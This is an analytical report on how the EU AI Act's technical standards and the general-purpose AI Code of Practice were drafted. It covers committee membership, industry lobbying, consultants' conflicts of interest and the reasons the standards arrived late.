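Even the size of JTC 21 is unclear. The Observatory found 143 people, the Commission's January 2025 response mentions more than 200 registered experts, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a figure of over 300. Hennessy and Mügge put the number above 1,000, but Kilian and colleagues give that figure for the national mirror committees combined, which seems more plausible.

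The Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added a few people whom it found through conference pages and similar sources. It sorted them by employer:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55%. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a conflicting survey, which a task group within JTC 21 had sent out in March 2025. The results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply does not include exact shares or a response rate, and the public cannot check the results because they are on a platform that requires a login.

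Thirteen months earlier, however, the Commission had acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The membership may have changed in between. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from JTC 21's secretariat, says that many experts who were new to standards drafting had joined. But the task group launched its questionnaire only two months after the Commission's earlier statement, so a change in membership probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

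The treatment of consultants may explain more of it. The Observatory groups them with companies because they may be working for corporate clients. In the questionnaire, a self-employed consultant could reasonably have chosen "independent". If all 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample had done so, companies would make up 38% of the sample and everyone else 62%. Some consultants, such as those who work for Deloitte or Ernst & Young, presumably would not have chosen it.

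The difference could also come from the members the Observatory did not find. If JTC 21 had 300 members, the search missed 157 of them. People outside companies and consultancies were 45% of the members it found, and they would have to be 86 of the missing 157, or 55%, to make up a majority of the committee. The Observatory sees no reason to think some members were more likely than others to mention the committee online, but consultants who sell advice on AI rules have an obvious commercial reason to do so.

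The questionnaire has the opposite weakness, because nobody outside knows who answered it. Suppose 180 of a committee's 300 members come from industry, and 30% of them respond, compared with 60% of the other members. Industry would then have 60% of the seats but only 43% of the responses (54 of 126). A trade union representative chairs the task group that ran the real survey, so there is little reason to suspect the group of favouring companies. But campaigners may have been keener than engineers to answer questions about inclusiveness.

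Both headline claims could therefore be true of the same committee. A full list of members with their employers and clients would settle the dispute about shares of committee membership, but it would not show who drafts the standards.

The Observatory's numbers also give less support than its text suggests to its claim that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. That claim rests mainly on its interviews. The Observatory counted four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives came from American firms. That is about 13 people, or 9% of the sample, which was also civil society's share.

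Its figures for the mirror committees are better evidence, because some national bodies publish their members. In Britain, more than half of the 89 members came from industry, about one in five were academics and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 came from industry. In France, industry had more than half of the seats, academics and researchers 18% and civil society 4%. These committees decide how their countries vote, whereas the questionnaire covered only JTC 21's working groups. But these are only three of more than twenty countries, and the Observatory sorted the members into these categories itself.

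### What insiders say

Several researchers have interviewed people involved in the standards work. Gornet and Herman (2024), in *A peek into European standards making for AI*, interviewed 16 experts and also attended meetings of JTC 21. They found that public and private bodies, and large and small companies, experience the process differently. The experts agreed that the system is hard to understand, that too few people are available to work on AI standards, and that the discussions are highly diplomatic. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis that seems to draw on the same interviews, adds that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money to take part.

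The other interview studies have narrower designs:

| Study | Whom it interviewed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | More than ten people active in AI standardisation | A campaign group chose the quotations, and several speakers are anonymous |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Seven named experts in spring 2022, plus a workshop with 25 people | JTC 21 had only just begun its work |
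| Kilian and colleagues | 23 organisations that develop AI | Few of them take part in the committees |
| Hennessy and Mügge | Ten people off the record, from October 2024 to March 2025 | The researchers spoke to whoever was available and willing |

These studies overlap, so their roughly fifty sources are not all independent. For example, trade union representatives appear in both the Observatory's investigation and the Ada Lovelace Institute's paper. Most people the Institute approached declined an interview, and its seven interviewees included employees of Huawei and Ernst & Young as well as consumer and union representatives. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab funded the Institute's project.

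Consumer and union representatives told the Ada Lovelace Institute that their work had little effect. Saint-Aubin commented on a 60-page standard and found the unions' suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled that six years of contributions to another standard had changed one line. But David Filip, who worked on standards for Huawei's Irish research centre, said that even industry experts are lucky to see one to three lines of their own in a final text. Having little effect on a text therefore doesn't show that a committee ignored consumers in particular. That would require comparing how often the committee accepted requests from each side, as researchers have done for American rules.

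Two of Giovannini's other examples are more informative because they compare a standard with evidence or a decision from outside the committee. During work on an international standard for the surface temperature of household appliances, ANEC collected evidence from specialists in burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe. Industry representatives wanted to keep those limits, which Giovannini attributes to the higher cost of safer materials. Experts from five large lift manufacturers dominated the drafting of a European lift standard and chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for visually impaired people. The Commission declined to cite that standard in the Official Journal.

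Both accounts come from one side of the argument, and neither concerns AI. The Institute wrote that there was no sign at the time of a similar problem in JTC 21. The examples still suggest looking for influence where independent measurements exist but a committee prefers current industry practice.

Start-ups complain as well, mainly about larger companies. Kilian and colleagues spoke to organisations with between five and 4,000 employees, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Only a small fraction took an active part in standards work. Most small and medium-sized providers said they were involved "rarely" or "irregularly", because they lacked staff and knowledge of the process. Several said the process favours large corporations and called the discussions "one-sided". Many feared the standards would be harder for small firms to meet.

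These complaints are plausible, but most come from organisations that seldom attend the meetings. The researchers are not neutral either. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, Ebel works for the same company, and Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute. *Making digital regulation work* describes the research as a study by the Association and the Institute. Its recommendations include postponing the AI Act's deadlines.

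Kilian and colleagues also say that large American technology and consulting companies often make up the majority of standards committees. The Observatory's count does not support this for JTC 21. The roughly 13 representatives of American companies and all 24 consultants, whatever their nationality, together make up only about a quarter of the sample.

The interviewees agree most closely on the advantage of paid, experienced staff. *Generative AI and international standardization* reports that full-time standards experts know how to use the procedures and so find it easier to advance their employers' agenda. A Commission official told Hennessy and Mügge that people win arguments in standards work through knowledge, not political pressure. That still favours whoever can pay for the knowledge. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long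 time, told the Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape how everyone else approaches the draft.

In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes heated debates about the participation rules among the hundreds of experts involved. The Ada Lovelace Institute also interviewed Smith.

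### The international committee

JTC 21 can adopt or adapt international standards instead of writing its own from scratch, and agreements between the European and international bodies give international standards some priority. The main source for AI is SC 42, a subcommittee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Hennessy and Mügge count 51 participating and 26 observing members, including the national bodies of the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. About 20 of SC 42's 82 published or planned standards overlap with the European work.

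Data on SC 42's individual experts are poor, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown of them by employer. The Observatory found that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. JTC 21's records listed an editor for seven of the ISO and IEC standards on its programme, and six of those editors represented companies. Interviewees who had attended both committees said that large technology companies were far more dominant at the international level.

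The imbalance is not peculiar to AI, as older research found a similar pattern in standards bodies generally. The Observatory cites a 2004 study of ISO in which industry was "clearly the largest stakeholder group" and, together with consultants, supplied half of the participants. Academics and researchers made up less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3%. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites *The New Global Rulers*, a 2011 book by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, for the view that standards bodies typically rely on employees of large technology companies and involve civil society very little. Only around a fifth of the roughly 19,000 CEN and CENELEC standards support EU laws, and the rest are voluntary rules that industry writes largely for its own use.

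Access for other groups is also less secure at the international level. EU law guarantees the four recognised stakeholder organisations a place in the European committees, but international committees decide case by case. Some ISO and IEC committees have refused requests from the unions, the small-business organisation and the environmental coalition, though Hennessy and Mügge do not say that SC 42 was one of them. Saint-Aubin did take part in ISO's work on AI, and Filip, who led the trustworthiness working group there, said the union expert had shaped its agenda.

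Companies can write an international standard and still fail to get Europe to accept it. The Commission, for example, judged the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The standard's concept of risk would have let firms weigh people's rights against opportunity and profit. A Microsoft employee edited the international standard and later the corresponding European project. An expert who sat on both committees described "a big push" by large technology companies to use the international text. JTC 21 instead agreed to review it line by line and depart from it where necessary.

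This is one of the few cases where a company held the editor's post, observers knew what the large companies wanted, and the outcome is public. The large companies did not get what they wanted, at least not in full, probably in part because the Commission has the power to refuse a standard.

### Expertise and leading posts

The European Commission does not think a large industry presence is a defect. It says the committees need companies' expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejected the Observatory's proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups to the standards committees, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

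Standards committees need people who build AI systems, because without them they could easily write tests that do not work. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists several reasons why AI is unusually hard to standardise, including its partly random behaviour and immature evaluation methods. Requiring experts to declare their employers and clients, which the Observatory also proposed, would not exclude anybody. The Commission's main objection is that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect the standards bodies' business model.

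Many of the experts do not want to make the value judgments that the work requires. Ansgar Koene, who led a JTC 21 working group, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that members "dance around" terms such as an "appropriate level of accuracy". They write procedures and documentation requirements instead, and leave the thresholds to public authorities. James Davenport, a British representative, thought it unreasonable to expect a standards committee to decide questions that legislators had left open.

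This restraint limits what any group can gain from a seat, because the committee sets no threshold for a company to weaken. But it does not necessarily protect the public. If neither the law nor the standard sets an acceptable level of risk, the provider has to set it, at least until an authority or a court disagrees. Adding campaigners to the committee would not change that unless the committee were also willing to set the level itself.

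The Commission points out that other interests hold some of the leading posts. SBS leads Working Group 2, which is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness with a co-chair from ANEC, which also has experts in every working group. ECOS, the environmental coalition, mostly follows the work. Groups without guaranteed places are active too, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

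The leadership of Working Group 2 is probably the most valuable of these posts. The Observatory argues that the people who lead SC 42's working groups have significant power because they decide when there is consensus. If so, the same must be true of SBS, the small-business organisation, at JTC 21. But SBS represents companies, so its post does more to balance small firms against large ones than to balance the public against industry. Small firms may want a standard that is clear and cheap, and such a standard is not always strict.

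Small firms could have a different interest in standards for the most capable models, because many of them build products on models that other companies train. According to Kilian and colleagues, a firm that turns such a model into a high-risk system must meet the high-risk standards itself, though it may try to pass some of the work back to the model's developer. During the negotiations on the AI Act, large developers lobbied for the duties to fall on the firms that use their models. A start-up with ten employees might therefore side with safety campaigners against its model's developer over who should do the testing.

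## What the AI standards committee has delivered, and why it is late

By December 2026, the European Commission appeared to have cited only one AI Act standard in the Official Journal. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider of high-risk AI systems uses to check its own work. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists quality management as one of ten areas in which it asked for standards.

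The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 it issued a new request and moved the deadline to August 2026, as JTC 21's secretariat told the Council of the EU. The duties on many high-risk systems were due to start that month. The new deadline therefore removed the 16 months that companies would have had to adapt to the finished standards.

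Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows which standards were still drafts in July 2026. The prefix "pr" marks a draft. Standards catalogues give some later dates.

| Subject | Standard | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry ended 11 November 2026 |
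| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In enquiry from May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Drafts in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Planned in 2025 as a part of prEN 18229 | Not among the main drafts in July 2026 |

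### What the Commission found in the drafts

In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft against a checklist that the European Commission had agreed with the standards bodies. Under the checklist, a standard should fit EU law without reinterpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and use tests that others can reproduce. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems concerned the drafts' structure and scope, how detailed their technical requirements were, and how the standards fitted together.

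The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman which drafts had problems, or whether they were too vague or too detailed. Its answer is good evidence that the drafts were far from ready, but it does not show that companies had made them lenient.

In a later review, the Commission found that the cybersecurity draft did not yet meet the conditions for a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team began "a comprehensive redrafting exercise" in response, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the draft entered public enquiry more than eight months after its due date.

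The Commission now checks every requested standard before the public enquiry. This makes the Commission less likely to refuse a finished text, but officials and the committee may settle important points during the check, before outsiders can read the draft.

### Why the Commission refused ISO/IEC 42001

The international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. Companies that sell worldwide had reason to want it to satisfy the AI Act's quality-management duty too. In May 2024, the AI Office indicated that the standard did not fully match the Act, as Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

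ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the standard ISO wording, "effect of uncertainty", which covers good effects as well as bad ones. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a company finds that its recruitment software wrongly rejects some qualified older applicants. Under the ISO definition, it could weigh the cost of fixing the fault and the sales lost in the meantime against the chance of lawsuits. Under the Act, it has to start from the harm to the applicants. The draft European standard on risk management follows the Act. Its scope, as given in DIN's *AI Risk Management*, excludes "managing risk faced by organizations".

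There is less evidence about who wanted the ISO text. In its explanations, the Commission does not name anyone who argued for it, and the claim that large technology companies pushed for it comes from one anonymous expert. If that account is right, public review stopped a text that those companies preferred, but the account does not show what the rest of the industry wanted.

Supporters of the ISO text still got part of what they wanted. In November 2025, the standards bodies opened an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as an ordinary European standard. Companies can use the standard, but it won't give them a presumption of conformity.

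The refusal was also slow to have an effect, as the European replacement appeared 26 months after the AI Office's first signal. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC welcomed the replacement as a source of "stronger safeguards". ANEC's support is mildly reassuring, but its experts helped write the standard.

The Commission could point to a definition in the Act that the ISO standard contradicted. It would find it harder to reject a standard that used the Act's definitions but left the difficult decisions to the provider.

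### A process or a result

Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the risk remaining after a provider has taken precautions be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who should judge. The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN, so each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

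Two hypothetical companies sell recruitment software. Each sets a limit on the share of qualified applicants that its software may wrongly reject, then measures the actual share. A process standard requires each company to meet its own limit, while an outcome standard sets the same limit for every company, such as 5%.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own limit | 2% | 10% |
| Measured share | 3% | 8% |
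| Process standard | Fails | Passes |
| Outcome standard (5%) | Passes | Fails |

Under the process standard, Company A fails despite having the better software, because it set itself a stricter limit. It could pass by raising that limit to 4%. An authority might object that 10% is not acceptable, but once the Commission has cited a standard, the presumption of conformity means the authority would have to prove it.

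A process standard may still be the best the committee can write, because the same text has to cover recruitment software and systems that control power grids, and no single limit would suit both. The committee was also short of ideas about what to measure for bias. James Davenport, who leads the working group on these drafts, marked the section on measures of bias "help welcomed" in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). His group had also left out the Act's permission to use sensitive personal data for correcting bias, partly because it did not know how to standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary".

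A process standard also suits companies, because it lets them set their own thresholds. But it is hard to attribute the result to their influence, since many of the experts did not want to set thresholds anyway. The rush to finish may also have made the text less specific. JTC 21 set aside contributions for a catalogue of risks to complete the risk management draft sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026.

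### How late standards led to later duties

In April 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that standards expected in August would not be ready until 2026, and that the Commission might offer "temporary alternative solutions". In September, the Danish presidency of the Council asked governments whether the delay could justify a pause in applying the Act. The governments were divided, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*.

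On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have delayed the high-risk duties until standards and other support were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Duties for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as lifts, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Their amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of these duties would have applied.

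Without the postponement, companies would have faced those duties with no cited standard. That was a real difficulty, but it did not make a delay of 12 to 16 months inevitable. Standards are voluntary, so companies could have shown compliance in other ways, and the Commission could have relied on guidance or common specifications.

In an open letter in July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission said there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 as planned.

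That sequence is consistent with successful lobbying. But the standards were still unfinished in November and some governments were open to a pause, so the Commission had other reasons to change its mind. The companies failed to delay the model duties, which could rely on the Code. This also suggests that the missing standards helped their case for delaying other duties.

### Why the standards are late

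The committee has missed every deadline, but it has not been unusually slow. An unrealistic timetable explains much of the delay. Standards usually take two to five years, so the risk management project, which DIN says began in April 2024, would normally finish between April 2026 and April 2029. The Commission made its first request early, but legislators did not settle the text of the Act until 2024, and it was published that July, only nine months before the April 2025 deadline.

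The subject is also difficult. Smith points out that the Act requires standards in areas with no state of the art. But his other examples show that EU standards can run late without this problem. The revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade, and cybersecurity standards for radio equipment came so late that nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments.

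Commission officials told JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen that the standards were late largely because of a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people had registered for the meeting, so the committee presumably had enough members but too few with the time and skill to write. The datasets project was still appealing for contributions that December. But the Commission set the timetable, so it has an interest in this explanation. The committee's secretariat put more emphasis on the complexity of the work and the number of newcomers to standards drafting.

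Disagreement played a part. In late 2025 the working group on risk management was reviewing more than 400 "reconsideration requests", according to ETUC, which does not say who made them. They could have come from companies trying to stall or from consumer groups trying to strengthen weak clauses. Parliament's inquiry into diesel emissions heard witnesses and examined records, which allowed it to report that carmakers had reopened settled questions, but nobody has held a similar inquiry into JTC 21.

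There is no public evidence that companies deliberately slowed the work, and the timing makes deliberate delay unlikely to be the main reason the standards are late. The delay was public knowledge seven months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Until that proposal, a late standard threatened to leave companies with duties in August 2026 and no easy way to show compliance. A company might have slowed the work in the hope that politicians would postpone the duties, but that would have been risky. The incentive to delay was stronger between the proposal and the adoption of fixed dates, because under the proposal slower standards could have meant later duties.

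Even if companies did not cause the delay, they may have gained influence from the response to it. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC told JTC 21 to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The boards also allowed publication without a final vote if the enquiry vote was positive (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Experts whose employers pay for their time are more likely to be active already, and without the final vote, national bodies lose a second chance to stop a text.

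MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that the people leading work on several standards had asked the boards to restore the normal search for consensus. They may have been defending fair procedure or their own control over the texts. The boards wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026, but the cybersecurity draft, at least, will miss that date.

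### Standards for general-purpose models

JTC 21 does not appear to have started work on standards for general-purpose models. In November 2025, its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, described the committee's standards as "currently distinct" from the Code (Hallensleben (2025)). Two months earlier, the technical boards had postponed all new projects outside the Commission's request until the committee had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. None of the main drafts that Portail Qualité listed in July 2026 is specifically about general-purpose models or systemic risk.

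There is therefore no drafting group with members to count. One likely participant is SaferAI, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced models and already attends JTC 21 through a national delegation.

The international committee SC 42 is doing the work closest to a European standard on advanced models. It is drafting guidance on the risks of generative AI systems and a series of standards on testing AI. Because JTC 21 can build on these texts, SC 42, where industry reportedly has a heavier presence than in JTC 21, may make the early choices for the European standard. If an SC 42 text used the AI Act's definition of risk but let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, the Commission could not reject it on the ground it used against ISO/IEC 42001.

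The first AI standard took 41 months to get from the Commission's request to the Official Journal. If the Commission requested standards for advanced models in January 2027 and the first took as long, it would have legal effect in June 2030. Until then, providers would continue to rely on the Code.

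## Lobbying and access in the drafting of the EU code for advanced AI models

Providers of the most capable models will probably rely on the Code for several more years, so it matters who had a say in its wording. The AI Office originally planned to draft it in private. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the office opened the process and appointed independent experts as chairs after public and political pressure. In September 2024, just before drafting began, CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, published recommendations on how to design the process (CCIA 2024).

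The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had expressed interest. They wrote the drafts and led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first plenary, held online on 30 September 2024. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing, usually within about two weeks. ACT (2024), an association of app developers, submitted comments on the first draft.

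| Text | Published | General feedback forms | Forms for the working group on risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 | Not listed |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 229 | 150 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 158 | 107 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | No comment round | No comment round |

The numbers of forms are approximate and come from a document request that the researcher Mateus Carvalho made through the website AsktheEU. The number of forms of each kind fell by about 30% between the second and third drafts. This fall would fit Wagner's theory of information capture if the groups that gave up were those with few staff. But some participants may have stopped writing because they were satisfied, and the totals do not show who dropped out.

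### Who could speak to the drafters

Only providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, in addition to the plenary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they attended these workshops as the Code's "main addressees". The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and the fourth round was in late March 2025. The Commission said in its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) that each draft reflected views from these workshops and from the working groups.

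According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of a reported list of invitees to the provider workshops. The investigation reports that some 350 other organisations could attend only the plenaries and working groups, where participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on each other's. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular.

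Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, said that participants had no chat function and could react to speakers only with emojis. She also said that civil society got a single workshop, after the third draft, where officials told attendees that only minor changes were still possible. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen to look for allies.

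Other claims come from anonymous sources, who told the Observatory that the AI Office sometimes avoided controversial questions and never circulated minutes of the provider workshops, although it had promised to. Carvalho's correspondence indicates that the Commission holds minutes of five workshops, so outsiders may eventually be able to check what companies said there. Both campaign groups oppose corporate lobbying and chose whom to quote. Most of the people they quoted were participants who were unhappy with the process.

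The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody received any "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the provider workshops.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". By head count, Google was right. The list of invitees implies about 30 providers, or 8% of the organisations taking part, and a group that small could easily lose a vote on which questions to ask. But if speaking time were divided equally, a two-hour meeting with 30 companies would give each four minutes, while one with 380 organisations would give each 19 seconds. Both complaints can be true, because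 Google's was about the number of developers taking part and the Observatory's was about access.

There are practical reasons to talk to providers separately. They know how long an evaluation takes, what records they already keep and which safeguards fail in ordinary use, and they may be unwilling to discuss their failures in front of 1,000 people. The AI Act also gave them the leading role in drafting and allowed others to support it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because it included civil society, which the law did not require.

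Confidentiality is a weaker reason for keeping the workshops closed. Companies spoke there in front of their competitors, so they are unlikely to have revealed much that was secret. The AI Office could probably have given everyone a summary without losing the companies' cooperation.

### The last three months

Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and outsiders saw no further draft before the Code appeared on 10 July. In the third draft, the chairs promised to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible", but they also asked for more time to deliberate among themselves and with others (the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)).

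*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) makes the most serious allegation about this period, that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. If so, those companies could object to particular words that everyone else had not yet seen. Nemitz had recently retired as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Oueslati works on the AI Act at The Future Society, a non-profit, so both were well placed to hear about such meetings. But they wanted a stricter code, and they cite no document or witness for this claim.

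Other evidence does little to settle the matter. Gardhouse and colleagues also mention concerns about privileged access near the end, but Oueslati is one of that paper's three authors, so it is not independent confirmation. Regnier's denial does not answer the allegation because it came about two months earlier.

It is also unclear how a private meeting with the Commission would have changed the text. After a member of the European Parliament complained about differences between the Act and the Code, the Commission said it could only judge the Code as a whole, not amend it (the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). On that view, a company that persuaded an official still needed the official to persuade the chairs. It is quite possible that officials did so, since the AI Office had appointed the chairs and organised their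 work, but there is no public record of it.

Parliament had even less formal power and could not vote on the code. Seven of its members who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to protest against the third draft (Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

### Consultants with clients in the industry

The AI Office contracted the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS to support the drafting. All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, during the drafting. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, which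 pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

The companies and the think tank had advertised most of these ties themselves, so there is little doubt about them. There is less evidence about what the consultants did. The Observatory's unnamed sources said that the consultants handled communications, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. Summarising could matter a good deal because hundreds of forms arrived on each draft. The chairs may have known some comments only from a summary, which can omit an objection without anyone noticing. Nobody has presented an example of a slanted summary. Wavestone declined to say which tasks it had done, and the other two did not reply.

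Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the Observatory consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought they could still be a political problem, and that it would be important to know whether the consultants had declared them.

In May 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They had a precedent in an earlier Ombudsman inquiry into a study contract that the Commission had awarded to an investment management company. After that inquiry, the EU changed its procurement law to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest, according to the Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*.

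The Ombudsman had published no outcome of the complaint by December 2026. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* listed the Ombudsman's three open inquiries on AI in spring 2026, none of which concerned the consultants. The Ombudsman may have closed the complaint or never opened an inquiry, so the lack of a published outcome is not evidence for or against the accusation.

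### What one company asked for

Some lobbying papers are public because Germany requires lobbyists to file them in a register. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper in English about the second draft, does not name a company. The lobby register of the German parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag (2025), shows that the sender gave it to the Finance Ministry on 17 February 2025. The sender is almost certainly Google, because the paper's entry has the same time stamp, to the second, as Google Germany's entry in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025).

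In the paper, the company warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". It objected to mandatory third-party risk assessments, saying they could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. It wrote that "independent testing should be preferred" but did not explain how this would differ from third-party assessment. It asked to report model size in bands instead of exact numbers, and said that publishing details of training infrastructure would create security vulnerabilities. It added that reporting every six months would keep essential staff from their main work.

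Some of these points may well be right. An attacker could plausibly use a description of a company's data centres, and a regulator may learn as much from a range as from an exact count. The objection to outside assessment is harder to trust, because an outside assessor could delay a profitable release and officials cannot easily check how long the delay would be.

Google adapted its description of the drafters to its readers. In its English paper for the ministry, it said that "members of civil society" led the working groups. *AI Act Code of Practice*, a one-page German paper sent to members of parliament on the same day, correctly called the leaders scientists and academic experts, and asked for a fundamental revision of the Code.

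German ministries could not edit the Code, but national governments had a say in whether to approve it. The Observatory obtained other papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Both companies asked, in identical words, for the drafters to make large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk. The Observatory concludes that the companies coordinated. They may have, or both may have copied a trade association's text, in which case the two submissions would still not be independent.

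In the English paper, Google also asked that copyright checks be subject to "reasonable efforts". The third draft, published 22 days later, used that phrase for checks on datasets that companies obtain from others. This is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, but it does not show that Google caused the change. Many companies were making the same complaint about copyright, and the chairs may already have been rewriting the clause.

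Trade associations made broader demands in public. In April 2025, twelve of them published *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), which called for a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" text. They considered the third draft encouraging but insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. A month later, a joint industry statement from EuroISPA (2025) presented the Code as the perfect opportunity to carry out the Commission's own plan for simpler rules.

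### Why a signature is worth something

The AI Act's duties apply to a provider whether or not it signs the Code, but a provider that refuses has to prove compliance by other means. Suppose that this would cost three companies €10 million, €8 million and €4 million a year, and that each signs only if following the Code costs less. A code that costs €9 million a year to follow gets one signature, and one that costs €7 million gets two. To get all three, the drafters have to bring the cost below €4 million. If the Commission wants every signature, the company with the lowest cost of refusing in effect limits how much the Code can cost to follow. The Commission can't see these figures, so every company has a reason to understate its cost of refusing.

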